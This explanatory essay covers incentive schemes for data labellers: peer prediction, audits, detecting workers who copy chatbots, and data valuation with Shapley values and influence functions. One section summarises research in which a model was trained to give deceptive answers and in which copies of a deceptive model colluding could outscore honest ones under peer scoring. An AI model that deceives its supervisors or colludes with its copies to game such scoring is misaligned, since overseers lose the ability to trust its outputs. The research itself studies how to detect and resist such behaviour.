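In many supposed tests of the Bayesian truth serum, researchers never explained the scoring and just told participants that honest answers would earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77%, while a second group, whose donations were real, gave 44%. A third group, whose donations were also hypothetical but who heard that honesty would pay best, said 47%.

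A data vendor could easily make the same announcement, that workers earn the most by being honest, whether or not it has a working payment rule. But the claim may be false, because it holds only if the other workers are honest and the rule's assumptions are met. People who label data every week have a much better chance of discovering this than participants in a single survey, who have little. Lehmann warns that overusing the announcement could make respondents distrust the instructions.

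Some trials are more encouraging. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants saw their scores after each question but heard nothing about honesty. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the scores. Lehmann also describes two trials of the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching a peer's answer when that answer is rare. In one, students graded classmates' work, and in the other, clickworkers reported on themselves. Both showed small but statistically significant improvements in data quality, although it isn't clear that participants understood the payment rule.

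### Audits against peer scores

A buyer can stop workers from all taking the same shortcut by having a trusted expert check some items. For the items the expert doesn't check, the buyer can either pay workers based on a peer score or pay everyone the same amount. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that paying by peer score usually requires more expert checks than paying everyone the same, even though it uses more information.

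If unchecked items earn flat pay, Ana's best choice doesn't depend on what her colleagues do. As with gold questions, care is worthwhile if the share of items audited, times the extra pay that care earns on an audited item, at least makes up for the extra effort.

In the running example, suppose the expert is always right and the buyer applies the subtraction rule to Ana's answers and the expert's, at $5 a point. A careful worker averages 0.192 points, or $0.96, on an audited item. A worker who judges by length, or always says "first", averages zero. If care costs $0.20 an item, the buyer has to audit about 21% of items to make care worthwhile. If the expert is right only 80% of the time, the share rises to 35%.

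Now suppose the buyer pays for unchecked items by peer score, also at $5 a point. Workers earn $2.50 per item if they all go by length, compared with $0.58 if they are all honest, before accounting for effort. The buyer has to audit about 74% of items before workers do better by all being honest. Cutting the peer payment to $0.50 a point lowers this to 34%, which is still more than flat pay requires.

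The peer score makes audits less effective because it rewards Ana for staying with the group. Audits then have to outweigh both that reward and the effort of working carefully. The researchers proved this for peer prediction rules from a dozen papers, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's and Shnayder and colleagues'. The proof doesn't cover Prelec's original truth serum or Miller and colleagues' rule, which aren't universal as the researchers define the term. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also report that a peer-grading system based on audits and flat rewards worked well over three years in a large class.

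Their comparison counts only audits and ignores how much the buyer pays workers. This makes sense when the reward is a grade or badge, but less so when it is a wage. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares peer scores and audits by what it costs to get a given level of effort. The paper cites earlier simulations in which peer scores responded to a change in effort about as well as random checks of 20% of tasks, once workers were already making a reasonable effort. In that case, peer scores could save a buyer a lot of expert time.

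The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues assume that workers honestly report what they see and choose only how hard to work. This assumption rules out the possibility that all workers report length instead. Peer scores may keep honest workers careful, but audits are a better way to stop a shortcut that has already spread.

A buyer might also need fewer audits if it used workers' reports to decide what to audit. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019), the chance of an audit depends on which of two grades a student reports and how many others report the same one, so the system can check suspicious patterns more often than ordinary ones.

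### Scores that rank people badly

Even if everyone is honest, a peer score can be a poor guide to who did good work. Suppose a careful worker and a coin flipper each receive 20 independent scores under the subtraction rule, and are always compared with careful colleagues. The coin flipper scores higher overall about 26% of the time, and still does so about 11% of the time with 100 scores each.

In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) studied how closely payments track the quality of each person's reports. They simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four classmates' submissions per assignment, for up to 15 assignments. The students reported honestly but differed in effort and in how generously they graded. The researchers then repeated the test on real grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

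A simple method did well in both tests by scoring each grader on how far their grades were from the average grade for the same submission. With enough simulated assignments, these scores tracked accuracy almost perfectly. Most of the peer prediction rules, including a version of Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement, ranked graders less accurately than this method did. The main exceptions were two rules to which the researchers had added a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability.

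Graders can game the simple method by moving their scores towards what they expect the average to be. Burrell and Schoenebeck found that the methods that ranked honest graders best were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Adding the statistical model made some methods better at both ranking honest graders and resisting strategic reporting. Their graders used a scale from 0 to 10, so the exact ranking of methods may not carry over to tasks where graders choose between two answers.

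Noisy ratings also weaken the incentive to work. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several payment rules on three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX. Correlated agreement produced steadier payments than the other rules, but graders disagreed so often that the gain from effort was fairly small under all of them. If workers can barely see effort raise their scores, they will be tempted by a shortcut that raises them immediately.

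### Pass marks and prizes

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that scoring rules that give honest workers the highest score on average can fail to make honesty the best strategy when pay depends on crossing a threshold.

One version of correlated agreement uses every item both to reward matches and to calculate the amount subtracted. Suppose Ana and a careful Ben label the same 20 items from the running example. If Ana always says "first", her match rates on the same item and across items are identical, so her score is exactly zero whatever Ben reports. If she works carefully, her score averages 0.1152 but falls below zero by chance about 13% of the time. A vendor that suspended everyone with a negative score would remove about one in eight careful workers and nobody who always said "first".

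Prizes for the highest scores can encourage the opposite kind of cheating, which is always giving the less common answer. The Peer Truth Serum pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. In the running example, careful workers say "second" on 32% of items, so a match on "second" pays about 3.1 points and a match on "first" pays about 1.5. A worker who always says "second" averages only 1 point per item, compared with 1.26 for an honest worker, but has a 32% chance of the top payment instead of 16%. Someone who needs an exceptional score on a short batch could reasonably take that gamble.

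One remedy is to pay workers through a lottery for a fixed prize, in which a higher score gives a better chance of winning. The worker can only win or lose, so the best strategy is again the one with the highest average score. But a single lottery loses most of the information the buyer gained by averaging over many items. With plain agreement over 100 items, the payment becomes one-tenth as responsive to effort, relative to its random variation. Running separate lotteries for small groups of items recovers part of the loss.

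Zhang and colleagues also propose a rule called enforced agreement. The buyer decides in advance how many times each answer should count, say 50 of each in a batch of 100. If Ana says "first" 68 times, the buyer changes 18 of those answers, chosen at random, to "second" when calculating her score, then pays her for matches with Ben. This removes the advantage of overusing the popular answer. They proved that, when there are two possible answers and careful workers agree more often than chance, a worker paired with an honest colleague has at least as good a chance of reaching any given score by answering honestly as by answering dishonestly.

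They also simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 items and received a bonus for scoring above a threshold set at the 75th percentile. A given level of effort cost the buyer less under enforced agreement than under the other rules they tested. Its advantage over paying in proportion to the score grew as the buyer demanded more effort.

Enforced agreement still fails against the length shortcut, because its guarantee also assumes that the other worker is honest. Workers who pick the longer answer already say "first" about half the time, so the buyer changes few of their choices, and these workers match each other on nearly every item. Careful, honest workers in the same batch would match on about 58% of items.

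## Scoring workers who all consult the same AI models

The length shortcut works only if enough workers settle on it, and an AI model's opinion is easier to settle on. Anyone can get one in seconds, even when the two answers are the same length. Two workers who ask the same model will usually get the same reply, even if they have never communicated.

AI opinions are also often right, so a worker can gain by copying them even if no one else does. Suppose a chatbot picks the better answer in 95% of the pairs in the lopsided batch, where careful workers are right 80% of the time. If Ben works carefully and Ana copies the chatbot, the subtraction rule gives her 0.1728 points per item, compared with 0.1152 for careful work. A lone worker who judged by length scored zero, so careful work was at least an equilibrium there, but it isn't one when workers can copy this chatbot. Ana would be tempted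 to copy even a chatbot slightly less accurate than she is, because copying saves effort.

### Paying only for agreement beyond the AI's

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang and colleagues adapt correlated agreement to this problem:

1. The buyer asks a chatbot to label the items.
2. It sorts the items into groups by the chatbot's label, so that one group holds the pairs where the chatbot chose the first answer and another holds the rest.
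3. It applies correlated agreement within each group, so the answers it compares across different items always come from the same group.
4. It averages the results within each group and weights the groups by size.

If Ana copies the chatbot, she gives the same answer to every item in a group. That answer matches Ben's answer to a different item as often as it matches his answer to the same item, so her score averages zero whatever Ben does.

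The method works for any cue the buyer can observe. The earlier remedy for the length shortcut used it by grouping items by which answer is longer. This cuts the score for following length to 0 and leaves careful workers with 0.1152.

| Ana | Ben | Length, ordinary rule | Length, conditioned rule | Chatbot, ordinary rule | Chatbot, conditioned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.1152 | 0.1152 | 0.1152 | 0.0309 |
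| Copies the cue | Careful | 0 | 0 | 0.1728 | 0 |
| Copies the cue | Copies the cue | 0.50 | 0 | 0.3542 | 0 |

The chatbot columns use the 95% accurate chatbot. Conditioning on its labels removes the reward for copying, but also most of the reward for careful work, because the chatbot's label predicts most of what two careful workers would agree on.

### Asking the right model

The zeros assume that the buyer gets from the chatbot exactly the labels that the copiers submit, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it has a usual choice for each pair, which is unrelated to quality and favours the first answer half the time. If each run departs from that choice 5% of the time, two copiers average 0.077 points. If runs depart 10% of the time, copiers average 0.1152, the same as careful workers. In the 10% case, the buyer can lower the copiers' score to 0.035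 by asking the chatbot three times and grouping items by the majority answer.

The problem is bigger if the buyer and the workers use different models. If their chatbots agree on only 70% of pairs, and neither varies between runs, copiers still average 0.42 points, not much less than the 0.50 they earn without conditioning.

If the buyer doesn't know which model workers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score with each likely model and keeping the lowest. An honest worker should score reasonably well with all of them, while a copier should score badly with at least one. They tested this with cheaters who used one of two models, both known to the buyer. Workers who copy from a model missing from the buyer's list could still go undetected. If every cheater used a different model, older methods would work better, because the copied answers would agree less with each other and stand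 out from the crowd's answers.

### Which strategies the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues proved two versions of their guarantee. The stronger one covers any strategy, up to a small error. It requires that a copier's label reveal almost nothing about the correct answer, or about another copier's label, beyond what the buyer's own AI labels already reveal.

The weaker guarantee covers "naive" strategies, such as reading some of the pairs and copying a chatbot or guessing on the rest. It requires that two careful people's answers share more information, beyond what the buyer's labels contain, than the answers of two copiers or of a copier and a careful person.

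To check these conditions, the researchers had five AI models label each item three times, with the three labels representing two copiers and the buyer. They compared these with labels from pairs of human workers. The stronger condition generally failed. Even when all three labels came from the same model, the copiers' labels were still related after conditioning on the buyer's.

The weaker condition generally held when the buyer used the copiers' model. The one exception was GPT-4 on preference data, where two copiers shared more information (0.256 on the researchers' measure) than two people did (about 0.225). This exception is awkward because GPT-4 was probably the most capable of the five models and preference data is what chatbot developers buy.

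Neither guarantee reliably covers workers who blend their own judgement with the AI's. Suppose the form also asks whether the preferred answer is much better or slightly better, and careful workers agree on this no more often than chance. Workers could choose the better answer themselves and use the second question to report the chatbot's choice. With the chatbot that varies in 5% of runs, they would average about 0.159 points if the buyer used their reports to estimate which combinations count as matches. Honest workers would average 0.115. The blended reports score higher because workers can agree both on their own judgement and on whatever part of the chatbot's choice the buyer's label failed to capture.

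Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies impractical because workers have to do the work before they can blend. That seems right for elaborate schemes like this one. But a worker who reads both answers, feels unsure and follows the chatbot is also blending, and people who use chatbots for a second opinion probably do this often.

### Tests on simulated cheaters

The researchers tested their rule on two existing datasets. In one, MTurk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other contained 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each rated by two ordinary workers and two experts recruited through Prolific.

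Nobody knew which real workers had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of workers copied an AI model, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the dataset's most common answer 90% of the time. The buyer's labels came from a separate run of the same model the copiers used.

They measured success by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real worker outscores a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the method tends to rank cheaters above real workers. The results for preference data were:

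| Scoring method | Average AUC, GPT-4 copiers | Worst-tenth AUC, GPT-4 copiers | Average AUC, four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Agreement only where workers differ from the AI | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.76–0.94 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Estimated error rates | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.92–0.97 |
| Conditioned correlated agreement | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91–0.93 |

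The worst-tenth figure is the AUC that a method failed to exceed in a tenth of the simulations. "Estimated error rates" is a method from 1979 that alternates between estimating the correct answers from workers' labels and estimating each worker's reliability from those answers. It does not use the buyer's AI labels, yet it matched or beat the new rule for every model except GPT-4.

GPT-4 was different because its preferences were so close to people's. Before conditioning, its labels shared more information with a human worker's labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. The older methods therefore mistook workers who copied GPT-4 for unusually good ones. Workers who copied the weaker models stood out as inaccurate, so a buyer could find them without a special rule.

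On the toxicity data, the new rule improved on ordinary correlated agreement by only 0.01 to 0.02 when cheaters copied GPT-4. The gains were mostly larger when they copied the other models. With 15% of workers copying an AI, the new rule beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one case even when the buyer labelled only half the items.

The result for GPT-4 on preference data was good even though the weaker condition failed there. This is probably because at most a fifth of the simulated workers copied GPT-4, so the buyer mostly compared copiers with real people. If most workers copied it, the rule could reward them, because two copiers shared more information than two people did.

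An AUC of 0.85 is also a weak basis for dismissing anyone. Suppose 150 of 1,000 workers cheat, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that flags 5% of honest workers would flag about 64 cheaters and 42 honest workers.

Real cheaters could behave differently from simulated ones by editing the chatbot's answers, switching models or copying only on difficult items. Some of the "honest" workers may have cheated too, which would make the rule look worse than it is. The tests show that the rule can detect straightforward copying, but they involved no payments, so they provide no evidence that it would discourage copying.

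### When the AI's labels are nearly the same as people's

The five models in these tests, which also included GPT-3.5 and three small open models, are far behind current ones. If AI labels come closer to people's, conditioning on them leaves less for careful workers to earn. In the lopsided batch, with careful workers still right 80% of the time and care costing $0.20 an item, the effect is:

| How often the chatbot picks the better answer | Careful worker's average score | Minimum value of a point |
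|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1152 | $1.74 |
| 80% | 0.0847 | $2.36 |
| 90% | 0.0539 | $3.71 |
| 95% | 0.0309 | $6.47 |
| 99% | 0.0070 | $28.68 |

Gold questions became expensive for a similar reason. At $28.68 a point, luck would also mostly determine a worker's pay on any normal-sized batch.

If a chatbot's labels were the same as people's, the buyer would lose little by not paying people. But the buyer can only find out whether they are the same by collecting independent human judgements, and labels copied from the chatbot would make its labels seem closer to people's than they are.

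Zhang and colleagues warn that if AI becomes much better than people at a task, what people agree on beyond the AI's answer might be mostly shared mistakes. If Ana and Ben both fall for a confident but wrong answer that the chatbot correctly rejects, the rule rewards them for their mistake. The researchers therefore recommend the rule for subjective questions, or for tasks where human experts are still the standard.

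Even on questions of taste, the rule gives workers with unusual but sincere preferences no credit for differing from the chatbot unless others differ from it in the same way.

### Written feedback

Many contributors write explanations or critiques, and two honest people rarely word these the same way. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), extends peer prediction to such text by using an AI model as the forecaster. Ana's score depends on the probability the model assigns to Ben's review when given hers.

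Suppose Ben writes that a paper's main proof has a gap, and the model initially gives that remark a 1% chance. If Ana's review mentions the same gap and raises the chance to 20%, her score rises by about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. This is the rule of Miller and colleagues, except that the model supplies the probabilities, which the buyer had to know in their version.

A lazy review can also help predict Ben's review. If it mentions that the paper is about machine learning, Ben is more likely to discuss training. A second version of the mechanism therefore gives the forecaster a synopsis first, such as the paper's abstract. Ana then earns nothing extra for repeating the abstract, because the forecaster already has it. Before scoring, another AI model rewrites both reviews in a standard style so similar phrasing doesn't count as agreement.

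Lu and colleagues proved that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the forecaster's probabilities are close to the true ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. They tested both versions on reviews of 300 papers submitted to the 2020 edition of ICLR, a machine learning conference. In 500 comparisons, they replaced a human review with an AI-written one and measured the change in score:

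| Mechanism | Review written by | Average fall in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the abstract | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| Without the abstract | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 |
| With the abstract | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| With the abstract | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 |

Human reviews scored higher on average in all four cases, but single scores were very noisy. The score changes roughly followed a bell curve, so a human review would score higher than GPT-4's about 56% of the time without the abstract and 64% with it. For the human reviewer to score higher 95% of the time, a buyer would have to average scores over about 135 papers without the abstract, or 20 with it.

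Conditioning on a paper's abstract removes only the most superficial shortcut. A model that reads the whole paper can comment on details the abstract leaves out, and two reviewers who submit its comments will agree on those details. Zhang and colleagues tried conditioning on an AI-written review instead. They had GPT-4 turn each review into 19 scores for qualities such as novelty and clarity, removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the AI review's scores, and compared what was left. In simulations based on reviews of 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, this identified cheaters better than comparing the scores directly. Their proofs don't cover this version, and they describe it as a preliminary step.

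A buyer could also ask an AI judge to compare each text with a reference text. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested AI judges and other scoring methods on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They checked whether scores fell when they removed content and rose when they added filler, changed the style or exaggerated claims. AI judges agreed best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation. Scores based on mutual information resisted it much better, especially a new one that compares texts statement by statement.

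However, the theory behind those scores assumes that the two texts have nothing in common except the task. If the worker and the author of the reference text consulted the same chatbot, this assumption fails, and the shared chatbot content can raise the worker's score.

### When the contributor is an AI

Developers also train models on answers written by other models, and these answers are just as hard to check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored AI models' answers with a rule similar to Lu and colleagues'. A small model predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is how much seeing its answer raises the log-probability that the small model assigns to the first participant's answer.

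In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The scores came from a model with 135 million parameters and were produced without using correct answers. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings from an AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

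Smaller predictors often did better than larger ones. Qiu and colleagues compare the predictor to a juror. A weak juror relies more on a witness than a juror who could work out the answer alone, so an honest witness helps the weak juror more and a deceptive one does more harm. AI judges, in contrast, did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

The rule was much less dependable on some subjects and with some predictors. Across areas of mathematics, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a predictor of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Preference labelling is probably closer to the humanities than to mathematics, so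 these results are discouraging for buyers of preference data.

Collusion is a more basic problem. The researchers proved that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium yields a higher payoff, but only for models that share the same beliefs about how likely different answers are. They didn't prove that the rule resists groups that deceive together. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, honest models still scored better when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

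Half of a group of human workers would need some coordination to deceive in the same way, but this could be normal among AI contributors because a supplier can run thousands of copies of one model. If that model has learned to deceive or has a mistaken belief, all the copies are likely to share the problem. A buyer who relies on peer scores would need participants from separately trained models, and even those could share errors if their training data overlapped.

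One advantage of copies is that the buyer can run the same AI on the same task repeatedly without the AI remembering its earlier answers. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) uses this to score an AI without any peers. The buyer runs the AI twice on one task. If the answers differ, the AI loses a point. If they match, the buyer runs it on new tasks until that answer appears again, and gives the AI one point less than the number of tasks this took.

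An AI that always answers "first" matches itself on the repeat run and again on the first new task, so it scores zero. One that flips a coin loses a point half the time and gains one on average the other half, so it also averages zero. On average, the score equals a measure of how much information the answers contain about the task. Robertson proved that it is an equilibrium for the AI to report its answers unaltered if its runs are independent and its behaviour stays fixed throughout the test.

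But the score doesn't distinguish information about quality from other information, such as length. In a batch where each answer is equally likely to be better and equally likely to be longer, an AI that always picks the longer answer averages 1 point, while an AI that judges quality and independently gets it right in 80% of runs averages 0.36.

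## Paying by measured improvement of the model

A buyer who pays contributors for how much their data improves the trained model can avoid rewarding shortcuts such as picking the longer answer. Labels based on length earn nothing if they don't help the model on the buyer's tests. But payment doesn't depend on how a contributor produced the data, so labels copied from a chatbot earn as much as a person's if they improve the model equally.

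Researchers call this data valuation. It starts with a utility function, which assigns a number, *U*(*S*), to any set of training data *S*. Diehl and Wilson (2025) explain in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that a utility function combines a learning algorithm, which turns the data into a model, with a metric, which scores the model. A common metric is accuracy on test items that the buyer keeps out of training. The buyer trains models on different combinations of contributions and compares their scores.

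### Three vendors, worked in full

Suppose vendors A and B hold identical data, which raise a model's accuracy by 10 points. Vendor C holds different data worth 6 points.

| Training data | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A, B or both | 10 |
| C alone | 6 |
| C with A, B or both | 16 |

The leave-one-out value is the fall in utility when contribution *i* leaves the full dataset *N*:

$$\phi_i = U(N) - U(N \setminus \{i\})$$

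Without A, the buyer still has B's identical data, so A's value is 16 − 16 = 0, and so is B's. Without C, the gain drops to 10, so C's value is 6.

The Shapley value averages a contribution's effect over all the orders in which the buyer could add contributions. Liu, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Data valuation*, write it as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[U(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - U(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

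where *n* is the number of contributors and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of contributors who come before *i* in order π. Three vendors can arrive in six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| **Average** | **5** | **5** | **6** |

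The Banzhaf value averages over all subsets of the other contributors, with equal weight on each:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}}\left[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\right]$$

Vendor A adds 10 to an empty set, 0 to B's data, 10 to C's, and 0 to B's and C's together. The average is 5, which is A's Banzhaf value. In this example, paying by Banzhaf value also gives A 5, B 5 and C 6.

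### What each rule rewards

Leave-one-out rewards data that nobody else supplies. It suits a buyer deciding whether to renew one contract, since dropping A alone would not lower the model's score. It is a poor guide to dropping both A and B, which would lower the score by 10 points. It also gives A and B no reason to supply anything. Shapley splits the credit between them for the improvement that either could have provided alone.

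The case for calling Shapley fair rests on four axioms, which Wang and Jia (2022) set out in *Data Banzhaf*:

- **Dummy player:** a contribution that adds the same amount to every subset gets that amount. C always adds 6, so it gets 6.
- **Symmetry:** contributions that have the same effect on every subset get equal values, as A and B do.
- **Linearity:** if the buyer combines two tests into one weighted score, the values combine in the same way.
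- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the utility of the full dataset, which is 16 here.

Shapley is the only rule that satisfies all four. Leave-one-out violates efficiency in the example, because its values add up to only 6.

Economists call a rule that satisfies the other three axioms a semivalue, whether or not it satisfies efficiency. Every semivalue is a weighted average of the effects of adding *i* to subsets of the other contributors, with weights that depend only on the subset's size:

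$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_{|S|}\left[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\right]$$

Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, proposed a family of semivalues with two adjustable parameters, α and β. The weight on each subset of size *k* is

$$w_k = \frac{B(k+\beta,\ n-1-k+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B* is the beta function, a standard function in statistics. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Shapley value. Raising α shifts weight to small subsets, while raising β shifts it to large ones and eventually gives leave-one-out.

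The rules differ more when datasets depend on each other. Suppose three other datasets raise accuracy by 12 points, but only if the buyer has all of them.

| Rule | Weight on each subset of size *k* | Pay to A, B and C | Pay to each of the three datasets that only work together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 if *k* = *n* − 1, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 6 | 12 |
| Shapley | $1/\left(n\binom{n-1}{k}\right)$ | 5, 5, 6 | 4 |
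| Banzhaf | $1/2^{n-1}$ | 5, 5, 6 | 3 |
| Beta Shapley (α = 4, β = 1) | Higher for small subsets | 8, 8, 6 | 0.8 |

Leave-one-out assigns a total of 36 points for a 12-point improvement, because removing any one dataset eliminates the whole gain. Banzhaf assigns only 9. Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency doesn't matter for machine learning, since a ranking is enough to find bad data. A buyer with a fixed budget does need the payments to add up to that budget, but can divide it in proportion to any of these values. The choice of rule still affects each vendor's share. Vendor C would get the whole budget under leave-one-out, 37.5% under Shapley and 27% under this version of Beta Shapley.

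These examples treat each vendor as a single unit, so a vendor can gain by splitting itself up. To avoid this, *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds up the Shapley values of a vendor's individual items.

### Too many models to train

To calculate exact Shapley or Banzhaf values, a buyer needs the score of a model trained on every subset of contributors. Three contributors have 8 subsets, and twenty have about a million. Leave-one-out requires only one model per contributor plus one trained on everything, but even that takes far too much compute for a large model with thousands of contributors.

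One solution is sampling, as in the Truncated Monte Carlo method. The buyer puts the contributors in a random order, adds their data one contributor at a time and retrains the model after each addition. Once the model is nearly as good as one trained on everything, the buyer counts the remaining contributors as adding nothing. The buyer repeats this with other orders and averages the results.

Wang and Jia found a more efficient way to estimate the Banzhaf value. The buyer trains models on data from random subsets of contributors, then estimates each contributor's value as the average score of the models trained with their data minus the average score of those trained without it. Each model therefore helps to estimate every contributor's value. If scores vary across subsets with a standard deviation of 2 points, 1,600 models give each value a standard error of about 0.1 points, whether there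 are 20 contributors or 2,000. With 2,000, however, most values would probably be smaller than the error. Wang and Jia showed that no other semivalue has an equally efficient version of this method.

The Shapley value puts substantial weight on small subsets of the data, but language models need a lot of data before they produce anything meaningful. The buyer therefore has to decide how to score a model that doesn't work. Lee and colleagues propose a minimum subset size. Diehl and Wilson note that one software package ignores subsets of fewer than five items by default, and that reasonable choices like this can change who gets paid.

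A buyer can also save money by training small proxy models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets. The datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a lower test loss, meaning smaller prediction errors, generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model that took 175 times as much computation to train. For the price of training one large model, a buyer could therefore train a proxy on every combination of seven vendors' data. A smaller proxy, trained with 1/370 of the large model's computation, was unreliable on two question-answering tests.

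The ten datasets included single sources such as Wikipedia and collections that software had selected for particular tasks. Data from two vendors whose workers follow the same instructions would probably differ much less, so the vendors' ranking on a small model might not hold as reliably on a large one.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an item from a single trained model. The basic formula is

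$$g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for training item *i*, which describes how that item would change the model's parameters, and $g_{\text{test}}$ is the corresponding gradient for the test. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss over all the training data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A large positive result means that removing the item should make the model do worse on the test.

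For a large model, *H* is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximation by tracing the effect of each training item's weight back through every step of training. This takes three to five times as much computation as training the model for each result to be explained, which would be prohibitive for 1,000 separate test items. But average test loss is a single number, so a buyer who pays by it needs only one such calculation to score all the contributors.

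Researchers check an estimate by removing random parts of the training data, retraining the model, and correlating the predicted changes in its test results with the actual changes. A correlation of 1 means the estimate ranks the removals perfectly, and 0 means it has no predictive value. The table combines results from Ilyas and Engstrom, Khaddaj and colleagues, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), and *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026).

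| Estimate | Model | Data removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Small image classifier | 1% | 0.96 |
| Best earlier method | Small image classifier | 1% | 0.25 |
| MAGIC | 2-billion-parameter language model | 1% | 0.97 |
| Earlier methods | 2-billion-parameter language model | 1% | About 0 |
| MAGIC, later test | Small image classifier | 1% | 0.91 |
| MAGIC, later test | Small image classifier | 5% | 0.78 |
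| Approximate influence | 124-million-parameter language model | 50% | 0.06–0.39 |
| Approximate influence | Large image classifier | Random subsets | 0.21 |
| The same, from a proxy 1,000 times smaller | Large image classifier | Random subsets | 0.19 |

MAGIC's near-perfect scores come from tests that removed only a small share of the data. A vendor that supplies a fifth of the data is harder to value, because Ilyas and Engstrom found that accuracy declines as the share removed grows. The decline is partly due to the method adding up the separate effects of items. If A and B each have a value of zero, the method predicts that removing both will have no effect, even if it would lower the model's score by 10 points.

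Estimates of how training data affects a model are easier to test by removing random groups of items than by removing a single item, whose effect may be tiny. Li and colleagues ran the harder test by training 2,550 small language models, 50 on the full dataset and 50 with each of 50 items removed. Averaged over the runs, estimates from the two methods they tested had correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the actual effects, which is too weak to set anyone's pay for a single item.

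The same estimates were more useful when applied to many examples at once. For each of ten test passages, Li and colleagues removed the 10% of the training data that their method ranked as least helpful. The model's average perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, fell by 2.7. Removing the 10% ranked as most helpful raised it by 7.9. *DATE-LM* (2025) also found that influence methods were better than text search at identifying the training examples behind a model's factual answers, and confirmed this by removing those examples and retraining.

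There is less evidence for large models. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to repeatedly retrain models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they tested whether one extra training step on the top-ranked items made the model more likely to produce the test answer. A contributor's pay could also depend on which attribution method the buyer picks. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cites earlier work in which some families of methods ranked the same data quite differently.

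### When chance outweighs the contribution

Training a model twice on the same data gives two slightly different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are usually random. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and one contributor's data raise average accuracy by 0.05 points. A single leave-one-out comparison, between one model trained with those data and one trained without them, would wrongly suggest that the data lower accuracy about 45% of the time. For the standard error to be half the size of the effect, the buyer would have to train 288 models with the data and 288 without.

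Paying nothing for negative values, instead of charging contributors, weakens the incentive further. With one comparison each, a contributor whose data add nothing would be credited with an average of 0.17 points through luck, and the contributor who adds 0.05 would average 0.20. Most of the payment would be for noise, and the difference in their average credit would be only about half the real difference in what their data add.

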